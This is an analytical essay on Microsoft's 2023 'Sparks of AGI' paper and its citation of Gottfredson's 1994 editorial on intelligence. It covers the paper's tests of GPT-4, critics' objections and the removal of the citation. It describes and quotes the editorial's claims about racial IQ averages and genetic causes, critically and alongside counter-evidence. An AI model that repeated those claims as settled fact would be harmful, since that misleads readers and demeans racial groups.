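# The Gottfredson citation in Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI" paper

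## What the "Sparks" paper claimed and how it defined intelligence

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft argued that OpenAI's AI model GPT-4 showed early signs of artificial general intelligence. To define intelligence, they cited Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1994), a newspaper editorial that also defended claims about race and IQ. The paper's main claim depended in part on this definition. Critics, including the linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected to the source, and the Microsoft team removed the citation.

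### The paper and its claim

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word and writes its answers by repeatedly making that prediction. OpenAI announced it in March 2023, but Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, saw it months earlier. Microsoft researchers described those months in *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the radio programme *This American Life*. After a demonstration in September 2022, a limited number of Microsoft staff signed non-disclosure agreements and got access to the model. They couldn't discuss it with anyone else, so a small group began meeting every Friday to compare experiments.

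Fourteen of them wrote up the results. The lead author was Sébastien Bubeck, a former Princeton professor who ran the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research. His co-authors included Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, and the mathematician Ronen Eldan, both of whom said they had started out as sceptics. Eldan had thought of language models as skilled bluffers, like his wife, a psychologist who can keep up a conversation with a mathematician for a couple of minutes without understanding it. He changed his mind after long mathematical discussions with GPT-4.

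Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. It roughly means AI that can do a broad range of cognitive tasks at about human level or above, unlike a narrow system that can only play chess or only recognise faces. Microsoft's "Sparks" paper, as quoted in Axios's *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), used the term for "systems that demonstrate broad capabilities of intelligence", including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at human level or higher.

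They did not claim that GPT-4 had all of this. They called it an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system and, according to Tech Newsday's *GPT-4 shows human-level performance* (2023), "only a first step" towards more generally intelligent systems. They also wrote that its performance across mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields was "strikingly close to human-level". Bubeck was less guarded when he announced the paper on Twitter, writing that "the sparks of #AGI have been ignited".

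The paper was a preprint, which its authors posted to a public repository without waiting for peer review. Authors can upload a new version of a preprint at any time, and the usual link then opens that version. The repository keeps the older versions public, so readers can still find a citation that the authors have removed from the current text.

### Why the authors needed a definition

AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast from the same month as the paper, Bubeck explained that his team did not rely on benchmarks because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, which might already have included any given benchmark and its answers. The team had good evidence that the data included BIG-bench, a large suite of tests. Google had hidden an identifying code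 in BIG-bench to check whether a model had been trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

Tests for humans had a different drawback, because they skip abilities that human candidates are assumed to have. On a set of mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, GPT-4 outscored every human user of the website that hosted them. Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. The interviews don't test, for example, whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow.

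Instead the team made up tasks that they thought GPT-4 had not met before, and printed what it produced. The paper ran to 154 pages by Bender's count, and large parts of it were GPT-4's own output. Unlike a benchmark, this method gives no score to compare with other scores. Clever answers can establish that a model is intelligent only if the researchers have said beforehand which abilities make up intelligence and which answers would display them. Bubeck said on the podcast that people recognise intelligence when they see it but find it very hard to define. A short list of abilities that dozens of professors had already signed must have looked like a convenient way round this difficulty.

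### The 1994 definition

"Sparks of AGI" opens by calling intelligence an elusive concept that has long challenged psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists. It then says that "a group of 52 psychologists" tried to capture its essence in 1994 by signing a broad definition in an editorial about the science of intelligence. Bender read this opening aloud on 7 April 2023 in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast she hosts with Hanna. She had first noticed the reference to the editorial near the end of the paper, in a discussion of the need for a more robust definition, and had then traced it back to the introduction.

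The definition is the first of the editorial's 25 numbered points. Gottfredson described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, "among other things", reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complicated ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The list was therefore not meant to be complete. In the next sentences, which people quote less often, she wrote that intelligence is more than book learning, a narrow academic skill or a knack for taking tests, and that it has to do with making sense of one's surroundings and working out what to do. A model that has learned almost entirely from text and attracts headlines by passing exams fits this part of the definition less easily than the first.

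"Sparks" was slightly wrong to call the signers "52 psychologists". Gottfredson had also invited anthropologists and sociologists to sign, and the editorial described its signers as experts in intelligence "and allied fields".

Gottfredson followed the definition with claims from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities and traits. In her second and third points, she wrote that intelligence tests measure intelligence, so defined, and measure it well, and that the various tests all measure the same thing. An IQ is a score on such a test, scaled so that the average of the reference population is 100. Gottfredson put about 3% of Americans above 130 and about the same share below 70. Later points of the editorial compare the average IQs of racial groups, and the trouble over the citation began with these comparisons.

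The word "general" has a technical history of its own. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the g factor is the single statistical factor that accounts for much of this correlation. The history in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) starts with Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that performance on any task reflects one general ability and another specific to that task. In the simplest form of his model, a person's score on test *i* is

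*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*g* + *s*ᵢ

where *g* is the person's general ability, *λ*ᵢ is the weight of that ability in test *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the part specific to the test. If all scores are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their weights. Two tests with weights of 0.8 would correlate at 0.64. Louis Thurstone argued in 1938 for seven separate abilities instead, such as verbal fluency and perceptual speed. John Carroll later arranged general and specific abilities in a hierarchy, which reconciles the two views to some extent. Carroll was one of the editorial's signers.

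All of this describes differences among people. Abilities that go together in humans may not go together in a machine. Bubeck pointed out that GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level mathematical problems but could also make elementary-school mistakes when adding two numbers. Someone who sees a person solve an Olympiad problem can safely assume that the person can add, but the same assumption failed for GPT-4.

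Psychologists would treat this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is said to measure in the population or system being tested. This was Bender's main scientific objection to the paper. Her example was the bar exam, which is meant to check whether people have the knowledge they need to practise law. She said that how well it does this for humans is debatable, but that nobody had shown that a pass corresponds to anything of interest in a language model. Bubeck's remark about job interviews comes close to the same point, but he took it as a reason to invent new tests for AI, whereas Bender called the paper failed science. Her objection also applies to the new tests, because researchers would still have to show that, for example, working out in writing how to stack eggs indicates the same thing in GPT-4 as it does in a person.

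### How GPT-4 compared with the definition

In the team's best-known test of reasoning, they asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. The older ChatGPT had suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, resting the laptop on the eggs, and finishing with the bottle and the nail. The team also tried a puzzle about beliefs, in which one man moves a cat while another is out of the room, and GPT-4 correctly worked out where each man would think the cat was. This is weaker evidence than the stacking answer, because the puzzle is famous and GPT-4 could have read many versions of it.

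The team tested problem solving mostly with mathematics and code. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Can ChatGPT Reason?*, an essay on the paper, lists requests for a 3D game and for a program to count the paths through a grid where the numbers along the path add up to a multiple of a given number. A New York Times story, which Khaleej Times ran as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, also describes a program that judged a patient's risk of diabetes from age, weight and blood tests. Other tasks required abstraction and combining ideas from distant fields. GPT-4 wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and a letter in the voice of Mahatma Gandhi supporting an electron's campaign for US president. It did worse at music, producing tunes in valid notation but with no grasp of harmony.

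Bubeck was most struck by a drawing of a unicorn. He had asked GPT-4, which had learned from text, to draw one in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code, and it wrote a program that drew a crude but recognisable unicorn. He was fairly sure that no such program existed online, though outsiders could not check. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to put the horn back. It placed the horn on the head, which is better evidence because a memorised drawing would have been of little help with that task.

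GPT-4 did less well at planning and learning. Sony Interactive Entertainment's essay credits it with everything on the 1994 list except planning, but Bubeck was more cautious. In a March 2023 talk at MIT, quoted by the computer scientist Cal Newport in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, Bubeck said that if one cares about solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and reasoning about new material, "then I think you have to call GPT-4 intelligent." That condition covers four of the seven abilities in the definition and leaves out planning, learning quickly and learning from experience.

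One of Bubeck's examples of failed planning was the equation 7×4 + 8×8 = 92. The team asked GPT-4 to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The answer is to replace the 4 with a 6, which a person finds by trying a few changes mentally before answering. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. It wrote one word after another and could not go back. Bubeck noted that a mistake, once written, became part of the text the model was continuing, and GPT-4 would then go on to defend it.

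Learning from experience was a harder problem because of how such models work. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and those weights then stay fixed while people use it. GPT-4 could pick up a good deal within a single session. The researchers could describe a software tool they had just invented, and it would use the tool correctly, but the next day they had to explain the tool again. Bubeck said that GPT-4 lacked two fundamental things, memory and learning, and that with them it would in his view qualify as AGI in the full sense. Planning and learning from experience are also two of the three abilities in his and his co-authors' own definition of AGI, so GPT-4 was "incomplete" in major ways by that definition.

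GPT-4 dates from 2023, and by late 2026 newer models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Early criticism of the claim

Much of the first criticism had nothing to do with the editorial or with race. Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of large language models, responded the day after the paper appeared and called it a press release "masquerading as science". He thought the phrase "early yet incomplete" was so loose that it might cover a pocket calculator or Siri. The authors can partly answer this with the 1994 definition, since a calculator cannot plan or understand complex ideas. The definition does not address his more serious complaint, that nobody could test the claim. Without access to the training data, outside scientists could not tell whether GPT-4 had reasoned its way to an answer or had seen something like it before. Testing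 GPT-4 on new tasks reduces that worry, but readers must still trust the authors' judgement of what is new.

Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because the Microsoft team had used an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI adjusted it to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches", and pointed out that the authors admitted in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal.

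Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois, was milder about the experiments and more worried about their effect on the public. Ringer told Wired, in comments their university excerpted in *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims". They argued that praising a system as highly intelligent encourages people to trust it even when it is deeply flawed.

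## What the 1994 editorial said about intelligence and race

The Microsoft team borrowed its definition of intelligence from a statement that Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist at the University of Delaware, wrote during the controversy over *The Bell Curve* (1994). In that book, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that IQ strongly affects how Americans fare in life, that black Americans have lower IQs on average than white Americans, and that genes are probably part of the reason.

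### Why Gottfredson wrote it

The controversy over the book peaked in the autumn of 1994. Gottfredson thought that many of the critics were misinforming the public about intelligence research, and she offered the Wall Street Journal an essay on the subject. David Brooks, an editor there, turned it down but said he would consider a short statement from 10 to 15 experts on what they considered mainstream knowledge, if it reached him within two weeks. She wrote a draft in a few days, asked half a dozen leading researchers to check it, then faxed it to a much longer list of academics. They had until five o'clock that Friday to sign or decline. They could not change the wording, and she did not tell them who else was on the list.

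The newspaper printed the statement on 13 December 1994, and the journal *Intelligence* reprinted it in 1997 with Gottfredson's account of how it came about. In a *Profiles in Research* interview (Wainer and Robinson, 2009), she recalled Brooks remarking that "it sure wasn't wimpy".

Gottfredson's connection with *The Bell Curve* went back further than the editorial suggests. She told Wainer and Robinson that in 1986 she and her husband, the sociologist Robert Gordon, had dinner with Murray and had to convince him that IQ tests were reliable and not culturally biased against black people. Murray later wrote the book with Herrnstein, and Gordon signed the editorial. The editorial was therefore not an independent check on the book, though this doesn't make any of the editorial's 25 points false.

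### From the definition to group averages

After defining intelligence in point 1, Gottfredson wrote that intelligence tests are among the most accurate of all psychological tests, though they do not measure creativity, character or personality. In point 5 she wrote that they "are not culturally biased" against black Americans or other native-born English speakers. She argued that IQ scores predict equally accurately for all these people, whatever their race or class.

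This is a narrow sense of bias. If black and white students who score 100 go on to earn the same college grades on average, the test is unbiased as a predictor, because it underrates neither group. But that could be true even if bad schools had lowered both the scores and the later grades of many black students. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association (APA) who had refused to sign, objected that point 5 made no allowance for unequal educational opportunity.

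In points 7 and 8, Gottfredson wrote that every racial and ethnic group has members at every IQ level and that the groups' bell curves overlap considerably. She put the average IQ at roughly 100 for white Americans and 85 for black Americans, with Hispanic groups about midway between, and Jews and East Asians somewhat above 100. If black and white Americans' scores both had the usual standard deviation of 15 points, about one black American in six would score above the white average.

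Points 9 to 13 are about why IQ matters. Gottfredson called it probably the best single predictor, among measurable human traits, of how people do in education, work and social life. A reader who accepts the points in order therefore agrees that the tests are fair, that the averages differ and that the difference is important before reading about its causes.

### Heritability and the gap between groups

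In point 14 Gottfredson gave estimates of the heritability of IQ that ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, and wrote that most of them showed genes playing a bigger part than environment in differences among individuals. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences among its members. In the simplest case, where genes and environment act independently,

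*h*² = genetic variance / (genetic variance + environmental variance)

High heritability within racial groups does not imply that a difference between their averages is genetic. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in 1970 with an example about seeds. Suppose a gardener sows half a sack of genetically varied seed in rich soil and the other half in poor soil. In each bed, genetic differences among the plants contribute 64 to the variance in their height, measured in square centimetres, and small differences in light and water contribute 16. The heritability of height in each bed is therefore 64 / (64 + 16), or 0.8, the top of Gottfredson's range. The plants grow to an average of 100 cm in rich soil and 70 cm in poor soil. Both beds got the same mix of seed, so the soil accounts for the whole 30 cm gap.

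Heritability is 0.8 within each bed, but that figure doesn't show whether the soils differ. When the beds are combined, each bed's average is 15 cm from the overall average, which adds 15², or 225, to the environmental variance and lowers heritability to 64 / 305, or about 0.21. Two different stocks of seed in identical soil could also give a heritability of 0.8 in each bed and a gap of 30 cm, but that gap would be entirely genetic. High heritability within groups is therefore compatible with either a genetic or an environmental cause of the gap between them.

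Gottfredson conceded in point 22 that there is "no definitive answer" to why the IQ curves of racial and ethnic groups differ, and that it is wrong to assume that the causes of differences within a group must also explain differences between groups. She added that most experts believe environment is important in pushing the curves apart, "but that genetics could be involved too". So the editorial presents a partly genetic cause of the gap between black and white Americans as a respectable possibility, but does not assert that the gap is genetic.

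Campbell thought the order of the points undid the concession in point 22. In an article published in 1996, after his death, he wrote that this order seemed to imply, whether Gottfredson meant it or not, that the gap had a genetic cause. The surrounding points give his charge some support. Gottfredson wrote that there was no persuasive evidence that the gaps were closing (point 19), that they are essentially the same when children start school as when they leave (point 20), and that black students from prosperous families score no higher on average than white students from poor ones (point 23). Each of these makes an environmental explanation look weaker, and she included no evidence against a genetic explanation alongside them. Campbell also disputed the comparison in point 23, because black and white parents with the same amount of education on paper had not had schooling of the same quality.

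### Who signed and who refused

Gottfredson sent 131 invitations. By the deadline 52 people had signed and 48 had declined. Of the 48, seven said that the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 said that they did not know enough to say, and 30 gave other reasons. She listed the remaining 31 as "not located before deadline". The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation that tracks extremists, says in its profile *Linda Gottfredson* that they ignored the letter. Her office telephoned people who had not replied within a day or two, so some of the 31 may have been away that week and others may have preferred not to answer, but the published figures don't show which.

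Gottfredson defended the result by pointing to the reasons people gave for refusing. Of the 27 who gave one, leaving aside those who did not know enough, 11 disagreed with the content. Another six objected to its lack of qualifications or its appearing as a group statement in a newspaper. Four feared for their funding or position, four did not want to be associated with the controversy or with other likely signers, and two did not want to sign "at this time". Gottfredson concluded that refusing did not necessarily mean disagreeing, which is fair. She also wrote that over a third of those who declined had shown reluctance to share their views freely. Ten people gave reasons of that kind, which is over a third of the 27 but only about a fifth of the 48 who declined.

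Four of the 11 experts who disagreed with the editorial's content rejected its conception of intelligence. So even the experts Gottfredson had picked did not all accept the definition that later appeared in "Sparks".

Campbell counted only ten measurement experts among the 52 signers. The Southern Poverty Law Center overstated this finding when it claimed that only ten were experts in the field, since a geneticist or neuroscientist can be an expert on intelligence without specialising in measurement. But some signers came from well outside psychology, including the ecologist Garrett Hardin and the anthropologist Vincent Sarich.

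According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, at least 20 of the signers had received money from the Pioneer Fund. The fund dates from 1937, and many scholars regard it as white supremacist. Its original charter favoured people "deemed to be descended predominantly from white persons" who had settled in the first thirteen American states. One signer, R. Travis Osborne, was a director of the fund, and two others, J. Philippe Rushton and Richard Lynn, later became its presidents. Gottfredson received $267,000 in grants from the fund.

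Gottfredson told Wainer and Robinson that she and her colleagues had spent months looking into the charges against the fund and that none held up. She said it paid for good research that nobody else would support, such as Thomas Bouchard's study of identical twins raised apart. In 1990 the University of Delaware barred its staff from taking the fund's money. An arbitrator ruled the next year that the university had violated her academic freedom by judging the substance of her work, and in 1992 it settled with her. The ruling was about her right to take the money and did not clear the fund. A grant does not make a finding wrong, and the funding matters mainly because Gottfredson offered the signatures as proof that the views were mainstream, when nearly two-fifths of the signers had ties to one small foundation with a known interest in the subject.

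### The American Psychological Association's report

The APA set up its own task force on the questions that *The Bell Curve* had raised. The psychologist Ulric Neisser led the 11 members, who published their report in the association's journal in 1996. Three of them, Bouchard, John Loehlin and Robert Perloff, had also signed the editorial. Gottfredson wrote that the report was more equivocal than her statement but that its conclusions "only reinforce" the claim that her points were mainstream. She cited, for example, its findings that people differ in intelligence, that tests can measure the differences fairly, that genes explain some of the variation within each race, and that intelligence affects how people's lives turn out.

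Gottfredson was right on those four matters. The task force put the heritability of IQ at about 0.45 in childhood and 0.75 by late adolescence, at least in the populations researchers had studied, which included few very poor families. It also agreed that the tests do not underpredict how well black students will do at school or college.

The two documents differ more on group differences. Gottfredson put the average IQ of East Asians above 100, but the task force cited more than a dozen studies in which Chinese and Japanese American children averaged about 97 or 98. She saw no persuasive evidence that the gaps were closing. The task force thought the gap between black and white Americans might be narrowing, since several studies of children since 1980 had put it under ten points, but it wanted larger studies before calling this established.

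The biggest difference concerns genes. The task force wrote that there was little direct evidence on whether genes caused the gap in average scores between black and white Americans, and that this evidence "fails to support the genetic hypothesis". It cited a study of children fathered by American soldiers in Germany after the Second World War. Those with black fathers and those with white fathers had the same average scores, although the study had possible confounds. Other researchers had used blood groups to estimate black Americans' degree of African ancestry, and found no significant correlation with IQ. The task force also pointed to the Flynn effect, a rise in average test scores of about three points a decade in many countries. Over fifty years, the rise was at least as large as the gap, so environmental change can produce a difference of that size.

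It did not claim to have found the cause. None of the cultural explanations had conclusive support, and it thought no one could then answer scientifically whether black and white Americans live in environments as different as Lewontin's two fields. Still, the editorial's phrase "genetics could be involved too" omits that the little direct evidence available was against a genetic explanation.

Robert Plomin, a behaviour geneticist and one of the best-known signers, told the BBC in 2015 that he regretted signing the editorial to the extent that it was "a distraction to my research". He stood by the basic facts about heritability but called some of Herrnstein and Murray's interpretations "quite bizarre" and said his own would be the opposite. *Blueprint by Robert Plomin*, a hostile review of one of his books in The Conversation, also quotes his remark about the distraction and complains that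 he has never expressly disavowed the editorial's view of race. His defence indeed doesn't address race, since the heritability of intelligence concerns differences within groups.

### Where scientific opinion stands now

Opinion has moved further against a genetic explanation since the 1990s. In 2024 Kevin Bird, John Jackson and Andrew Winston wrote in *American Psychologist*, the journal that had carried the APA report, that a "strong scientific consensus" opposes the claim that evolved differences between races help explain differences in cognitive ability. The scientist David Robert Grimes argued in a Scientific American opinion article, *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, that the racial gap in IQ has been closing for decades, far faster than any genetic explanation would allow. He attributed the gap to education, poverty and health,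 and noted that childhood iodine deficiency alone is associated with a loss of about 12 IQ points.

The genetic view still has defenders in psychology. Hicks points out in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* that professional societies in anthropology and human genetics have strongly condemned racist research, but mainstream psychology journals have kept publishing work that explains racial disparities by innate biology. Hicks is not a neutral observer and wants such work pushed out of science on moral grounds, but anyone can check the publication record. Some of these journals, including *Intelligence*, which had reprinted Gottfredson's editorial, had supporters of the genetic view on their editorial boards as recently as 2018.

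## The objections to the citation and its removal

### From the preprint to the deletion

The Microsoft team posted "Sparks" in March 2023. On 7 April, on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender described following its reference to Gottfredson's editorial. The editorial opens with a complaint that commentators on *The Bell Curve* had misstated the scientific evidence. Bender at first took this to mean that psychologists were disowning a racist book, and she called herself naive for thinking so. She then read aloud from points 5, 7 and 8, on test bias and group averages, and called the claims about averages "flat out racism".

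Bender also asked what IQ scores were supposed to predict. The editorial answers this in its later points, on education and work. Her better objection was that the testing situation itself measures how comfortable a child is with the way people talk in white middle-class families, whatever the questions are about. She named no studies, but if she is right, this fault would not count as bias in Gottfredson's narrow sense, because schools may reward the same way of talking.

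Hanna was more interested in how such a source ended up in a computer science paper. She thought computer scientists borrow whatever is convenient from neighbouring fields, and are drawn to intelligence because it looks measurable and has research behind it. She compared this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. She said its categories contain assumptions from 1950s psychology, though its makers do not necessarily believe them.

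Other people soon noticed the source. On 12 April Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, linked to the Southern Poverty Law Center's profile of Gottfredson and pointed out that "Sparks" was built on her definition. On Reddit, an anonymous user called ZenosTortoise wrote that Bubeck had also shown the definition in a talk about GPT-4. The post is weak evidence by itself, but Bubeck's remarks at MIT follow the 1994 wording closely.

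Gebru, who founded the institute where Hanna is director of research, aimed her published criticism at the whole attempt to build AGI, which she connects with eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. When she discussed this later in 2023 with the philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she mentioned neither "Sparks" nor Gottfredson. The citation suits her argument as an example, but Bender and Hanna were the ones who used it.

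The account of the removal comes from Hanna. In a December 2025 episode of the podcast, Hanna and Bender returned to the subject, and Hanna recalled that the paper had referred to Gottfredson until, she believed, Bender pointed out on Twitter or Bluesky who Gottfredson was. Hanna gave no date. She remembered the deletion as coming after Bender's criticism, but that doesn't prove the criticism caused it. There is no known explanation from Microsoft or any of the authors, and no known account of when they made the change or what they wrote instead. Comparing the versions in the repository could settle the date and the wording, but not the reason.

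### Whether citing the definition endorsed the editorial

The simplest objection is that the citation lent respectability to claims about race. "Sparks" presented the editorial as an authority, telling readers that 52 psychologists had signed its definition. Citing a source this way tells readers that it is reliable on its subject. The editorial also makes claims about the average intelligence of racial groups, and the same people signed those. A reader who trusts "Sparks" and looks up the reference therefore has some reason to trust the racial claims as well.

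Bubeck and his co-authors could reply that they endorsed only the one sentence they quoted. None of their experiments depends on the editorial's other 24 points, which they may not have read. Bender said in December 2025 that they "didn't read the second page". This is a guess, but it fits Hanna's explanation that they borrowed what was convenient. It fits less well with Bender's statement in April 2023 that if you scratch an AI practitioner "you find a racist". She offered no evidence of that about Bubeck or his co-authors, and carelessness is enough to explain the citation. Bender's own first impression shows how easily someone in a hurry could mistake the editorial for a rebuttal of *The Bell Curve*. But the editorial names the book in its first sentence, which should have been enough warning to read on.

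This reply would be convincing if "Sparks" had used the definition only for its wording. But the paper also states how many people signed it and what their profession was, which matters only if the signatures carry weight. If they do, they also lend weight to the suggestion in point 22 that genes could be involved in the gaps between groups. The damage was probably small, since people read "Sparks" to learn about GPT-4, but the paper could easily have avoided it.

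The Microsoft team had many other definitions to choose from. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published a collection of them in 2007. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) notes that decades of proposals had not led to a scientific consensus on any one definition. If the team found the 1994 definition in such a collection, separated from the rest of the editorial, they more likely never saw the claims about race. The borrowing would also be an older habit in AI research rather than one team's lapse, but the editorial would still be a poor authority to cite.

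### Whether general intelligence is a eugenic idea

Bender and Hanna also have an objection that would apply even if "Sparks of AGI" had cited someone else. They argue that anyone who speaks of general intelligence assumes that minds can be ranked on one scale. Eugenicists promoted that scale to rank people, and treated a person's rank as a measure of worth. In Bender and Hanna's view, researchers who try to build a generally intelligent machine adopt both the scale and the values behind it.

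In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) called human intelligence an ill-defined concept based on race science and on the idea that "a single number" can represent someone's cognitive abilities. Hanna went further, saying in December 2025 that ranking and quantifying intelligence is a eugenic project even when nobody involved has any connection with eugenicists. Dividing intelligence into ten abilities, as a recent definition of AGI does, makes no difference to her if the scores are then added up.

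Gebru and Torres reach a similar conclusion through history. Gebru told Truthdig that she had expected an indirect connection between eugenics and AGI and was surprised to find a direct one. Her main example was Ben Goertzel, co-author of what she called the first book on AGI, who in her account wants to build AGI to create beings that are no longer human. In April 2024 she and Torres published a paper arguing that the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". The Center for Genetics and Society carries the abstract. The link they describe is transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. Jaiswal (2025) reports in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, that they trace the movement's preoccupation with IQ to the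 same eugenics tradition.

The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and scientists who reject his views on heredity use it daily. The 1994 definition itself lists mental abilities and doesn't mention race or ranking.

That is true of the definition by itself, but in point 2 of the editorial, Gottfredson wrote that intelligence "so defined" can be measured and that intelligence tests measure it well. An IQ is a position relative to other people's scores, so anyone who measures intelligence by IQ also ranks people. Gottfredson moved directly from the list of abilities to the ranking, so the reply works only if we ignore point 2.

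The Microsoft team gave GPT-4 no IQ or overall score, but they did compare it with "human-level" performance, and Bender objects to that kind of language too. When she and Hanna discussed the newer definition of AGI, she said that talk of a gap between AI and human cognition assumes that both are on one scale. This is a fair warning about the word "level", but the comparison can be much looser than she suggests. Saying that GPT-4 writes code about as well as a professional and does sums worse than a child doesn't require combining the two abilities into one number.

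Even scoring machines with a single number would not imply that people who score lower matter less. That conclusion needs a separate moral premise, which Gebru and Torres try to supply by quoting prominent people in the AGI movement. According to Jaiswal, they accept that not everyone who works on AGI shares those people's views, so the quotations are weak evidence about the people who wrote "Sparks". Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questioned whether the label that Gebru and Torres coined for transhumanism and six related movements "actually tell[s] us anything" about Silicon Valley.

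A more moderate version of the objection still holds. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. But it also argues that political, social and ethical values shape every conception of intelligence, and that people disagree about AGI partly because they value different things. The 1994 list, for instance, favours abstract thought and quick learning and leaves out understanding other people. Anyone who adopts the list for AI is choosing what machines should be good at, and quoting it can hide that choice.

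### Whether the tests fit a language model

Bender's objection from construct validity is that any evidence about what exams and puzzles measure comes from people, and the same answer from a language model need not indicate the same ability. This objection comes from psychometrics and doesn't depend on the history above, so someone who agreed with all 25 of Gottfredson's points could still make it. Hanna, who calls herself ambivalent about psychometrics, credited the field with taking construct validity seriously.

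In her 2026 article, Bender gave another explanation for the apparent reasoning. She argued that the model reproduces patterns in how people use words, and that the researchers mistake this for thought. In her view, people always make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, and can't help doing so even when there is none. Joseph Weizenbaum found this out in 1966 with ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. "Sparks" runs the same risk, since the Microsoft team often judged GPT-4 by reading its answers and deciding how intelligent they seemed.

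But ELIZA could manage with so little because the kind of therapist it imitated hardly needs to know anything. It could not have written a working computer game. Whether code runs or a proof is valid does not depend on what the reader imagines about the author. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits "Sparks" with showing that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Such broad success is evidence of something, even if psychologists have not agreed what to call it. Four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics have since gone further, concluding in a *Nature* commentary described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that today's AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

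Bender wrote that claims about a model's capabilities remain unsupported without a theory of how it produces better answers than chance would. This asks too much, because people could tell that others were able to reason long before anyone had a theory of how brains do it. A narrower form of her objection is harder to answer. *On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes skill at particular tasks from the ability to acquire new skills, and a system with enough training can be very skilled but have little ability to learn new skills. The 1994 definition includes both, and the Microsoft team mostly tested skill at particular tasks.

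"Sparks" is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could do an unusually wide range of tasks, probably including some that were new to it. Calling this intelligence encourages people to expect other abilities that go with intelligence in humans, such as planning ahead or adding reliably, and GPT-4 often failed at these.

### What deleting the reference could fix

The deletion partly addresses the complaint that the citation lent respectability to the editorial, since new readers of the current version no longer see Gottfredson presented as an authority. But the older versions remain public, and because the deletion was silent, people who saw them can't tell whether the authors changed their minds about the source. If the authors kept the definition and removed only the name, readers also can't find out where the definition came from.

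Removing the citation does not address the charge that general intelligence is a eugenic idea. The paper's definition of AGI overlaps with the list of abilities in Gottfredson's 1994 statement and uses human-level ability as its standard. Hanna objects to that way of thinking about minds regardless of the source, so no change to the references could satisfy her.

Removing the citation also doesn't affect construct validity, because the experiments stayed the same. It could even make the problem worse if it left the paper with no definition for the tests to match. "Sparks of AGI" conceded that a more robust definition might be necessary. Replacing Gottfredson's definition with one would have been an improvement, but the paper would still have had to show that its tests matched the new definition.

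### The letter calling for a pause

Bender and Hanna discussed "Sparks" in the same episode as an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. The March 2023 letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, called for a pause in giant AI experiments. It cited "Sparks" and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 to support its statement that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

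The two podcasters belong to a group of researchers, often known as AI ethics, who focus on harm from systems that companies already sell. People in AI safety worry more about future systems that might escape human control. Bender and Hanna called the letter "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that repeats the industry's exaggerated claims about its own products. In their view, warnings that AI is dangerously powerful also advertise it. Gebru, who had published a reply to the letter with Bender and two co-authors, told Truthdig that the urgent problems were underpaid and traumatised data workers, the use of people's work without consent, synthetic text polluting public information, and false accusations based on face recognition.

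Bender also objected to how the letter cited her own work. The letter said that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, and the first source it cited was a paper on large language models by Bender, Gebru and their colleagues. Bender pointed out that the paper wasn't about human-competitive intelligence.

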